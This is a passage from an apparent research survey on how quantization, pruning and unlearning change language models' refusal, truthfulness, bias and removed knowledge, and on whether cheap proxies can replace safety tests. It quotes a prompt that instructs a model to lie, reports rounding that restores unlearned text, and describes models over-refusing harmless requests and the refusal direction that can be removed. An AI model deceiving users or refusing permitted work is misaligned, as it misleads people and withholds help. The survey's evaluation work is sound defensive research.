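Pruning usually changes a model more than quantization does, and the evidence of harm is more consistent. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) took four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters and removed between an eighth and a quarter of each model's layers, choosing those that changed their input the least. The original models refused 66% to 97% of 100 unsafe prompts, while the pruned models refused 29% to 51%.

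The pruned models also lost other abilities, keeping at most 7% of their original scores in mathematics and in calling software tools. Dhoka and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of 27 phrases near the beginning, and they didn't check whether the other replies were harmful. Some of those other replies may therefore be broken text. The researchers also didn't test larger models or pruning that removes individual weights.

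Developers rarely release a pruned model without first training it further to recover its abilities, and the choice of training data determines how it refuses. Dhoka and colleagues trained each pruned model on replies written by the unpruned original. When the training data included refusals, the pruned Qwen2.5-1.5B again refused about as many unsafe prompts as the original, which had refused 97%. But the original had also refused 51% of harmless prompts, and the retrained model learned this too, refusing 59%. When the training data left out refusals, the model refused only 6% of harmless prompts but also only 50% of unsafe ones. A score that averages correct behavior on the two kinds of prompt barely reflects this difference, since it was about 70% with the refusals and 72% without them.

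SmolLM2-1.7B showed the same trade-off. After training on an even mixture of data, it refused 75% of unsafe prompts and 21% of harmless ones. With a mixture chosen to maximize the total recovery of six abilities, including refusal, it refused 43% of unsafe prompts and 8% of harmless ones.

Very light pruning can also break refusal if it removes the wrong neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) note in *Addition by Subtraction* that refusal may depend on a small number of neurons, so removing only those can substantially undermine it. In that case, the share of weights removed is a poor guide to the damage. They propose removing these neurons gradually during further training while rewarding safe replies, so that other parts of the network take over. Across four models, this reduced the success of some attacks by up to 90%.

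Pruning can increase refusal when it is designed to. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a method for removing the parts of a model that contribute to unsafe replies. On one set of harmful prompts, the method raised the refusal rate from 55.7% to 93.2%. The pruned model gave lower probabilities to the first tokens of unsafe replies and higher ones to phrases such as "I cannot provide". A test on harmful prompts alone cannot show whether such a model also refuses harmless requests more often, as Kaya's Llama build did.

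### Compressing while protecting refusal

Ordinary calibration text gives a quantizer no information about refusal, so several newer methods also try to preserve refusal, or safety more broadly.

One approach is to find the parts of the model that matter most for safety and compress them less. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) does this for individual weights. It tests the quantized models in English, Korean and Arabic, which is useful because a model may refuse a request in one language and answer it in another. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to pruning by keeping the circuits that refusal depends on. With this method, Llama-2-7B-Chat pruned at a ratio of 0.3 failed to refuse in 21.6% of the cases where it should have, compared with 35.3% for an ordinary method at the same ratio. That is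 a clear improvement, but the failure rate is still far too high for a model that people could use to cause serious harm.

Another approach changes what the quantizer optimizes. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) keeps the quantized model's outputs close to the original's while also minimizing a contrastive loss, a penalty that moves the model toward wanted behavior and away from unwanted behavior. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantization step to restore a model's safety training, so developers don't need a separate round of training.

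Q-resafe repairs a model's safety after quantization. Chen and colleagues use the original model to construct pairs of better and worse replies. They train the quantized model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. They change only the weights that matter most for safety, to avoid damaging other abilities. They report that this restores the quantized models' safety to about the level of the originals.

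Builds made with these methods still need their own safety tests. A protected build is also rounded, so it has its own pattern of errors, and in Kaya's study the error pattern determined whether refusal rose or fell. The methods also use particular prompts to determine what to protect, so a build may refuse those prompts but comply with a jailbreak that the method's designers didn't include. Xu and colleagues' repair for Mistral halved the losses on ordinary harmful requests, but that result doesn't show how the same cache would perform under an attack designed for it.

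Many people adapt a quantized model to their own work by training it a little further, which can also undo the protection. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* finds that quantized models lose their safety training during this step much more easily than full-precision ones. It attributes this to rounding error, which first shifts the model's behavior and then distorts the training. Its proposed method, ExSQF, corrects for the error before training and makes a second correction afterwards. If a company trains a protected build on its own documents, the earlier test results no longer apply to the new build.

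## Honesty, bias and removed knowledge after compression

A compressed model can refuse every request the original refused and still give more false answers, rely more on stereotypes, or reveal information its developer had tried to remove. Testers have less practice measuring these changes than measuring refusal, and the common benchmarks often measure something narrower than their names suggest.

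### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

A model is truthful if its statements match the facts, and honest if they match what it represents internally as true. A model that represents Canberra as the capital of Australia but says "Sydney" is neither. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy.

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. When a calibrated model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence, it gets about 90 right. If its compressed build gets only 80 right, the build is less truthful, but it is still calibrated if its confidence has also fallen to 80%. If its confidence stays at 90%, it is overconfident by ten percentage points.

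| Test | What the model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| True/false statements | Labels simple factual statements | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Answers questions that invite common misconceptions | Truthfulness |
| Instruction to lie | Labels statements after a prompt tells it to lie | Mostly obedience |
| Probe | Nothing; a tester reads its internal values | Whether it represents the truth, which is half of honesty |
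| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Picks one of two people or "unknown" | Bias, and willingness to say "unknown" |

None of these tests measures calibration, because none compares the model's confidence with its accuracy.

### Truthfulness at 4 and 2 bits

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each original and its builds to label statements such as "The city of Jilin is in China" as true or false. Some statements contained "not", and others joined two claims with "and" or "or". These are some of the accuracy scores, in percent:

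| Model | Build | Simple | With "not" | With "and" | With "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 97.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 55.9 |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 95.1 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 54.6 |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 96.8 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 59.4 |
| | AQLM, 2-bit, first version | 85.1 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 48.8 |
| | AQLM, 2-bit, second version | 68.5 | 49.4 | 81.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 96.3 | 93.3 | 91.8 | 58.2 |
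| | AWQ, 4-bit | 94.1 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 41.6 |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 95.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Original | 98.0 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 90.2 |
| | AQLM, 2-bit | 97.2 | 94.8 | 93.4 | 84.0 |

Most 4-bit builds stayed within a few points of their originals. The exception is the AWQ build of Qwen2.5-14B, which lost 18 points on statements with "and" and 17 on those with "or", while the 4-bit GPTQ build lost almost nothing. As with refusal, the bit count alone doesn't predict the damage. One 2-bit build of Llama 3.1 8B did no better than guessing on statements with "not", though the study's text and table differ on which of the two versions failed. The 70-billion-parameter model lost much less at 2 bits.

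Results on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, depend on the scoring method. On its strictest multiple-choice measure, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 38.6% to about 36% at 4 bits and to 31% or 32% at 2 bits. When the models wrote their own answers, a judge model rated 60.1% of the original's answers truthful, and 59.7% of those from one 2-bit version. Because "I have no comment" counts as truthful, the judge also rated how informative each answer was. The original scored 27.5% and the 2-bit version 44.2%. The 2-bit version's combined score was much higher than the original's (26.4% compared with 16.5%), although it was worse at recognizing the right answer in the multiple-choice test.

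Fu and colleagues also tried DoLa, a decoding method that compares the predictions of early and late layers to favor factual answers. It raised the AWQ build's combined score from 13.9% to 17.5%, above the original model's score without DoLa. But DoLa also raised the original model's score to 24.1%, so the gap between the two grew.

### Lying on instruction

To study deception, Fu and colleagues compared 18 prompts placed before each statement. Some told the model to be honest, some told it to lie (such as "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies") and some were neutral. Prompts to lie often turned correct labels into false ones, while the honest and neutral prompts left accuracy fairly stable.

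The paper's abstract calls quantized models "very susceptible" to such prompts, but the 16-bit originals also gave false answers, so the experiment doesn't show that quantization makes models more deceptive. It is also weak evidence about whether a model would deceive a user who wants the truth, because the prompts told the models to lie.

The researchers then checked whether the models still represented the truth while giving false answers. They recorded the internal values in each layer just before the model answered, and trained a simple classifier on them, called a probe, to separate true statements from false ones. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing facts about one topic. For both Llama 3.1 8B and its 4-bit AWQ build, probe accuracy rose sharply in the middle layers and stayed close to 100% in the later ones, and it was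 nearly the same whether the prompt asked for honesty or lies.

So 4-bit rounding preserved the distinction between true and false in that model, even when its answers were false. However, the original model separated true and false statements more strongly than its builds did on a second measure, which divides the variance between the two groups by the variance within each group. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when choosing an answer. Probes also need statements whose truth the tester already knows, which rules out most cases where a lie would matter.

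### Thirteen measures for three kinds of compression

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, compared pruning, quantization and distillation on 13 measures, using more than 40 datasets. Their truthfulness score averages tests of misinformation, made-up facts and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong. Only sycophancy comes close to honesty, and the average can hide a change in it. Their fairness score covers stereotypes, disparaging judgments about groups and expressed preferences. In this table, 100 means that the compressed model scored as well as the original.

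| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, truthfulness | Llama 3.1 8B, fairness | Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | Qwen2.5-7B, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | 90.9 | 67.5 | 92.8 | 102.6 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 93.0 | 77.5 | 94.4 | 71.9 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 90.8 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 67.0 |
| Wanda, half the weights pruned | 88.7 | 85.0 | 93.6 | 58.2 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights pruned | 92.1 | 70.9 | 96.6 | 67.1 |
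| Distillation (Minitron-Width for Llama, Low-Rank Clone for Qwen) | 54.3 | 75.2 | 96.2 | 124.1 |

Truthfulness fell by 3% to 11% under quantization and this kind of pruning. Fairness varied far more, and no method was reliably best. For example, under AWQ, Qwen kept all of its fairness score, while Llama lost a third of its score.

Across 17 combinations of method and model, truthfulness tended to fall when general performance fell (a rank correlation of 0.73). The correlation was 0.36 for fairness and −0.04 for safety. Neither is statistically significant, but with 17 combinations a correlation must be at least about 0.48 to reach significance, so fairness may still follow performance to some degree. Even so, a developer who checks only general performance would learn little about changes in fairness or safety.

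### Stereotypes in multiple-choice answers

*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tested three models at five precisions on 12,148 ambiguous questions from BBQ, running each question five times. A question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which one was forgetful, without giving any information that settles it, so the right answer is always "unknown". The table covers the questions on which the original model never chose the stereotyped answer, and shows the share on which the quantized build chose it at least once.

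| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

Counting this way can produce false cases of new bias. If a model picks the stereotype 5% of the time on a question, it has a 77% chance of never doing so in five runs and a 23% chance of doing so at least once in the next five. Rath and Maliakkal didn't rerun the original models to measure this effect. But it would also appear in the 8-bit builds, where the rate of new bias was below 1%, so most of the increase at 3 bits must be real.

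The 3-bit builds chose the stereotype less often on questions where the original was already biased. But more questions moved toward bias, and the overall share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, while "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. Rath and Maliakkal describe this as a loss of "epistemic calibration", though they didn't measure confidence. General damage from compression may explain part of the change. Phi's perplexity rose by 83% at 3 bits, so that build was worse at predicting text in general. Mistral's rose by only 10%, so general damage is a weaker explanation for Mistral.

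Other results are milder. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara found that Qwen3.6-27B answered about 97% of ambiguous BBQ questions correctly at every precision from 16 bits down to 1.1. That model is about four times as large as Rath and Maliakkal's largest and was compressed with different quantizers, and either difference could explain the contrast. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* reports that quantization "consistently degrades" fairness, but its measurements are mixed. All five quantizers slightly improved Qwen2.5-7B on one combined measure of stereotyping and language ability. For Llama 3.1 8B, no quantizer changed a stereotype score by much more than one point on a 100-point scale.

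### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Ferrara is mainly concerned with bias that appears unprompted in ordinary conversation. In one test prompt, someone organizing workshops in Lisbon and Havana asks whether to enforce a strict schedule in each city. A biased reply would generalize about the cities' residents. The set has 320 such prompts in eight languages, and a judge model from another developer flagged a stereotype in 24% to 27% of the answers from three builds of Qwen3.6-27B. The same builds refused about 98% of directly harmful requests, as the original did.

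The experiment in Ferrara's essay for the website Tech Policy Press shows that refusal and multiple-choice tests miss a kind of bias that is common in open-ended replies. The essay also concludes that a compressed model can pass every test and still reach users "measurably more biased". The experiment doesn't establish this, because Ferrara never ran the 16-bit original on the open-ended prompts, and it might also have produced stereotypes in a quarter of its answers.

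Whether that bias appeared to grow with compression depended on the judge, as the first section described. Qwen3-8B, which found a clear rise, is the less credible judge. On a smaller set of 160 items, two judges from other developers agreed with each other 85% of the time, while Qwen3-8B's labels were uncorrelated with theirs. Qwen3-8B also flagged 48 answers from the 1-bit build, and another judge found no biased content in ten of them.

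A second benchmark gives better evidence of a rise in bias. On about 960 prompts from CEB, in which the model continues a text, the outside judge found bias in 13.5% of replies at 4 bits and 23.0% at 2 bits. Qwen3-8B found it in 3.5% and 21.9%. Increases this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they come from one model, and this test also left out the original model. In a comparison of five other model families, the change from 8 bits to 2 bits was too small to distinguish from noise.

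Ferrara's explanation is that training gives a model a wide margin for refusing harmful requests but a narrow one for avoiding stereotypes, which developers rarely train for directly. Rounding would then flip choices about stereotypes far more often, as it does other near-ties. This fits the results, but Ferrara didn't measure the margins. Letting the model reason before answering roughly halved the rate for Qwen, by Qwen3-8B's labels, but made almost no difference for Gemma-4-31B.

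Judges can also overcount changed answers. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) checked its judge against people and found that, on some datasets, only 40% to 55% of the bias changes the judge reported were real. When the judge reported no change, it was right 88% of the time.

### Knowledge that returns after rounding

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. Developers use it to remove private information, copyrighted text or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. One common method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse to make the unwanted text less probable. Used alone, this can ruin the model's other abilities, so developers usually combine it with either a penalty for changes in the model's other behavior or ordinary training on data it should retain knowledge of.

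Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, showed that rounding can undo this. They trained models to forget the Harry Potter novels, gave them the beginnings of passages, and scored how closely their continuations matched the books:

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After gradient ascent with the penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
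| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

The 4-bit build recovered most of the text. The last row shows that rounding does not by itself raise a model's score. Models treated with methods that tried to protect their other abilities kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. AWQ and GPTQ gave much the same results as simple rounding on a second dataset, of BBC news articles.

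This happens because unlearning changes the weights very little, since larger changes would damage other abilities. In the group of weights from the first section, a 4-bit grid had steps of 0.05. Suppose unlearning lowers one weight from 0.180 to 0.177. Both values round to 0.20, so the change disappears. An 8-bit grid over the same range has steps of about 0.003, so the two values round to different codes.

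Some weight changes survive quantization. If weights lie at random positions between grid values, a change of 0.003 pushes about 6% of them across a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by a full step. The quantized unlearned model is therefore close, but not identical, to the quantized original. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a second reason that removed knowledge can return in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They found that an unlearned model forgets only within a narrow range of weight values, so even small errors can move it out of that range. Its other knowledge tolerates much larger errors.

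### Unlearning that survives quantization

Most proposed solutions make larger changes to fewer parts of the network. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, trains only the parts most involved in the unwanted knowledge, at a higher learning rate. Wang and colleagues also restrict training to selected layers, and they simulate rounding during training so the model learns to forget despite it. The table shows results for 4-bit models trained to forget the BBC articles. All three gradient-ascent models also had ordinary training on articles they should remember. Lower scores are better in the first two columns, and higher scores are better in the last.

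| 4-bit model | Copied text | Facts to forget | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 50.1 | 47.7 |
| Gradient ascent with SURE | 21.2 | 34.6 | 32.0 |
| Gradient ascent with Wang and colleagues' method | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Trained without the articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |

After either method, the model knows about as little of the articles as a model that never saw them. But both methods also remove about a third of the knowledge that the model should have kept.

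Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freeze the original weights and train small added tables called adapters, which tolerate learning rates at least ten times as high. They merge the adapters into the weights before rounding. On the Harry Potter data, this raised one 4-bit model's score from 50.2 to 58.1 on the facts it was meant to keep. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) tests the mechanism directly by measuring the share of changed weights that cross a 4-bit boundary. Concentrating the changes in selected layers increased that share.

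Other recent unlearning methods also limit how much knowledge returns after quantization. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised the score on the news-article facts to be forgotten by 9.4 points, to 28.8, still below the 35.4 of a 4-bit model trained without those facts. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, including on a test of hazardous knowledge, though 4-bit rounding made the models somewhat less useful. Quantization therefore doesn't always bring back removed knowledge, but a developer has to test for it in each build.

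Testing only for forgetting is not enough, because a model that can't answer anything would pass. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) proposes such a test, a certificate for models whose accuracy on the data to forget stays at or below about 5% at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Their method was the only one to earn the certificate in all three training runs, but its models scored only about 4.5% on the data they were supposed to keep. The methods that forgot successfully at 16 bits but failed the certificate scored 51% to 54% on that data.

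Their finding that 8-bit quantization is harmless is also doubtful. Accuracy at 8 bits was exactly zero for every method, including four that had failed to remove the data and still scored 58% to 64% at 16 bits, so the simulated 8-bit rounding probably broke the models.

### Properties with no adequate test

Testers can't check whether compression preserved a property that they can't measure well in the original model. Deception that nobody asked for is the clearest case. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measures it by using a judge model to label whether a reply is intended to deceive. The judge receives only text, so its label is a guess about intent. A compressed model that made the same false statements because it lacked the correct information could get the same score.

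Deception may also appear only in long interactions, which are expensive to run. *LH-Deception* (2025) tested commercial and open models in simulated projects of 14 tasks, with 20 runs per model. A model that deceived no one in 20 independent runs could still have a true deception rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Detecting a change of a few percentage points between an original and its build would take hundreds of runs of each. Fu and colleagues list other forms of deception that their tests leave out, including lies of omission and statements made without regard for the truth.

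Judges disagree too much about the level of bias in open-ended answers for any one rate to serve as an absolute limit. Testers can still compare two builds by scoring both with the same judge.

It is hard to test whether knowledge is absent because, as with jailbreaks, failed attempts to draw out a forbidden fact don't prove that it is gone. The unlearned models in Zhang and colleagues' study seemed to have forgotten the novels at full precision, but simple rounding of their weights brought the text back. A comparison with a model trained without the data would be more convincing, but for a large commercial model that would mean repeating all of its training.

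## Whether a cheaper measurement can replace a safety test

A thorough safety test needs many replies and a reliable judge, and a developer who releases 20 builds of a model would have to repeat it 20 times. It is tempting to use a proxy, a cheaper measurement that takes the place of the direct test. The usual argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Compression changed the weights only a little.
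2. So the outputs changed only a little.
3. So the model's general quality held up.
4. So its safety held up too.

Each conclusion drawn from this premise can be wrong, although the premise is roughly true of many builds. Even at 4 bits, the typical rounding error is only about a tenth of the size of the weights.

### From weights to outputs

The same quantization method can affect two models very differently. Kaya quantized three chat models with the same 4-bit method and measured how much less probability each quantized model assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. The average log probability per token fell by 0.144 for Qwen2.5-3B but by only 0.038 for Llama-3.2-3B.

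The effect also differs between inputs. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 3-bit and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Texts that had large errors under one method tended to have them under others too, with an average correlation of 0.82 across 50 pairs of methods. A small average error can therefore hide large errors on particular inputs, and an average over only ordinary text doesn't show whether harmful requests are among them.

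Developers often report the change in outputs as an average KL divergence, which is hard to translate into changed decisions. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 altered copies of 19 models with their originals on the same text and counted how often the most probable next token changed. When the logits move by a small amount, the gap between the top two tokens changes in proportion to that amount, but KL divergence grows with its square. This gives roughly

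share of tokens changed ≈ κ × √KL.

Halving the movement of the logits therefore halves the share of changed tokens but cuts the KL divergence to a quarter. The factor κ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57, depending on the model and the text, so a KL divergence of 0.01 could mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens had changed. Total variation was much easier to interpret, because the share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases.

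Even an exact count of changed tokens doesn't show which ones changed. The first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether a model refuses a harmful request. A compressed model that changes 2% of the tokens in encyclopedia articles may change a much larger share of those first tokens, or almost none of them.

### From outputs to quality

If a compressed model's outputs barely change, its quality usually holds up. But individual outputs can change while the overall score stays almost the same. *The Vulnerability Window* reports a 4-bit reward model that got 88.38% of 2,985 comparisons right. The original got 88.41%, but the two models disagreed on 119 comparisons.

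### From quality to safety

Perplexity, a common measure of quality, can miss changes in safety. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it hardly rose when a 4-bit cache weakened Mistral-7B's refusals. In Kaya's study, half of Llama-3.2-3B's rounding error would barely have changed perplexity, but it still lowered compliance with jailbreaks. In Rath and Maliakkal's study, perplexity rose by less than 3% in the 4-bit builds that gave new stereotyped answers.

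A larger loss of quality doesn't reliably mean a larger change in refusal. Of Kaya's main formats, MXFP4 reduced the probability of the original model's replies the most in all three models, but it left Qwen2.5-3B's compliance in the forced-start test almost unchanged. Llama-3.2-3B lost the least quality at 4 bits but had the largest shift on jailbreaks.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar tested directly whether quality scores can replace safety tests. The audit covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models from four families. These combinations included up to seven GGUF precision levels per model and 11 builds made with AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. Of the three quality scores, BERTScore compares a model's reply with a reference answer by meaning, ROUGE-L compares them by shared sequences of words, and the third measures coherence. The safety tests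 covered refusal, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias.

Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of one quality measure and one safety measure, and calculated each pair's correlation across the builds of each model. Every pair correlated positively in some models and negatively in others, so quality was not a dependable proxy for safety. For example, BERTScore and refusal rose and fell together in three models and moved in opposite directions in the other three.

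This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because each correlation rests on only a handful of builds, and if quality and safety were unrelated, six correlations would still have mixed signs 97% of the time by chance. The result therefore doesn't establish that better quality goes with worse safety in any of the models, but a quality score unrelated to safety would still be no use as a proxy for it.

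Individual builds provide stronger evidence. Kadadekar classed a build as a hidden danger if its quality fell by at most two points, or rose, while its refusal rate fell by at least ten points. Nine builds met this definition, and a tenth (Mistral-7B at Q2_K) missed it because its quality fell slightly too far.

| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
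| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

A developer who tested safety only when quality looked poor would probably have approved all ten. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost both quality and refusal, so a quality check would have caught them.

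Rounding is unlikely to have made Llama-3.2-1B eight points better at answering questions. BERTScore probably rose because of something else, such as the length or style of the replies. A more demanding quality test might have found damage in some of these builds. The audit shows that the quality scores Kadadekar used are poor proxies for a safety test, but it doesn't show that all quality tests would be.

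Kadadekar checked the labels by having a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 items. It agreed with the first judge, Gemma 3 12B, on 89.9% of them. Agreement ranged from 73.8% on truthfulness to 98.0% on bias. Kadadekar reports that none of the ten builds changed category.

The size of the drops is less certain. Kadadekar also counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, and for one build the two methods differed by 65 points. The table's figures probably come from the phrase search. By the first judge's labels, the refusal rate changed by at most 57 points in any AWQ build, 51 in any GPTQ build and 8 in any Q3_K_S build. By that measure, the Q3_K_S build in the table would not reach the ten-point threshold.

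The audit also covered only models of up to about seven billion parameters and used single English prompts instead of conversations, and no person checked the judges' labels. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds were hidden dangers, but that isn't a general failure rate for those methods. In Prasad and Pal's larger study, most 4-bit AWQ builds refused at least as well as their originals. Still, a proxy meant to replace safety tests has to work on untested builds, and missing a safety loss of more than 50 points because the quality score improved is a serious failure.

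### Screening by how refusals begin

Kadadekar also proposes a screen for deciding which builds need a direct safety test. It relies on the observation that models losing their ability to refuse also tend to lose their standard refusal wording. The original model might open most refusals with the same few words, while its build uses many different openings and writes longer refusals.

The screen, called the Refusal Template Stability Index, compares the original and the build on four features: how common the most frequent opening is, the number of different openings relative to the number of replies, how evenly the replies are spread among those openings, and how long the refusals are. Kadadekar scales each change to between 0 and 1 and adds them up, giving more weight to the features that correlate most strongly with lost refusals.

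Of the 45 compressed builds, 23 scored below 0.10, the cutoff for low risk. The other 22 included all ten builds in the table. One feature alone, the number of different openings, flagged nine of those ten. But detecting all ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%, and Kadadekar set the weights and the cutoff using the same 45 builds. Refitting the weights with one build left out at a time gave the same result, but this left the features and the cutoff unchanged. Kadadekar therefore advises recalibrating the index before using it on other models or software.

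The index also saves less work than it might seem to, because computing it requires the build's replies to harmful requests. A tester who has those replies can give them to a judge and measure refusal directly.

### The refusal direction

Other proxies use a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt. The activations for one token form a list of several thousand numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with that many dimensions. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in this space mediates refusal in many chat models.

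Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for this direction in compressed models. For a given layer and token position, the calculation is

refusal direction = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests.

They repeated it for every layer and several positions, then chose the direction that affected refusal most. Removing the activations' component along this direction made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones.

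A tester could use a few hundred prompts, and no judge, to compare the refusal directions of an original model and its build. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, Chhabra and Khalili found similarities of at least 0.99 in quantized builds and 0.34 to 0.90 in pruned ones. They argue that this difference explains why quantized models stay safer than pruned ones.

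But they reported attack results only for the pruned builds, and those results fit the explanation poorly. Two pruned builds of Llama 2 7B scored 0.35 and 0.34 for similarity to the original, yet one failed to refuse 17% of plain harmful requests, about the same as the original's 16%, while the other failed to refuse 60%.

The measure also fails for quantized models in Kadadekar's results. Similarity stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including the one whose refusal rate fell by 68 points.

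One possible reason is that the direction can stay the same while the activations move along it, toward or away from refusal. Kaya measured this movement and found that it didn't reliably predict behavior either. In the forced-start test, the activations of Qwen2.5-3B's default 4-bit build moved away from refusal, which fits its greater compliance. But those of its MXFP4 build moved three-quarters as far, and it didn't become more compliant. Across 15 builds of that model, the correlation between the movement and the change in compliance was −0.44, not statistically significant. For Llama-3.2-3B it was −0.54 and barely significant, and the activations of the build whose behavior changed most moved the opposite way from what its behavior would suggest.

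Kadadekar tried other internal measures, including the model's uncertainty about its first token and the rounding error in neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Those neurons had 1.39 times as much error as the others, but this was true of both safe and dangerous builds.

### Decision margins

The most promising proxy is the decision margin, the original's lead for one choice over another, such as refusing over complying. A lead above 2ε is safe if no logit moves by more than ε. Margin-based prediction replaces that worst case with a typical error σ, which the tester estimates by running both models on sample prompts. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, then

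chance that a decision flips = Φ(−|m| / σ),

where m is the margin and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Averaging this chance over many prompts gives the expected churn. If the first token settles the decision, each margin takes only one step of computation, without a full reply or a judge.

Margins are a good guide to which decisions are at risk. In *The Vulnerability Window*, when one decision flipped and another didn't, the margin ranked the flipped one as riskier 92.7% of the time. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model that answers questions with a stated probability. Questions where the original's top answer had a probability below 70% made up 16% of the set but 86% to 100% of the flips, depending on the build. According to *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), quantized agents mostly made mistakes that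 their originals already made occasionally, and only 0.18% of the failures were new.

The number of decisions that will flip is harder to predict. For reward models that output a single score, the formula overestimated this number in all 30 settings in *The Vulnerability Window*, typically by 20% to 45%. For language models acting as judges, the formula sometimes underestimated it, and in the worst case predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip when 37.6% did.

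Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) use a different formula, which *Sirius-Tiamat* describes and tests. It predicts that a margin m becomes about c × m + b after quantization, where c is usually below 1, so margins shrink. Wu and colleagues applied it to 16 language models. *Sirius-Tiamat* tested it on an encoder, a model that makes a decision in one pass without writing text, and the formula predicted the flip rate on new items to within 1.3 percentage points at every bit width. The margins in that model hardly shrank, but they moved in one direction, with b going from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits. The same shift in refusal margins would lower the refusal rate, whereas errors in both directions partly cancel out.

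There is less evidence about refusal itself. Kaya, Razan and Shivam (2026) compared how random weight noise and real 4-bit rounding affect the margin at the first token of the reply. As expected, the refusals with the smallest margins in the original model were the ones that broke, but the noise model predicted fewer flips than rounding caused.

Ferrara argues that wide margins would protect refusal. If every margin were at least four times σ, the formula would give a flip rate of at most 0.003%. But Kadadekar's models stopped refusing many openly harmful requests, so a tester has to measure each model's margins.

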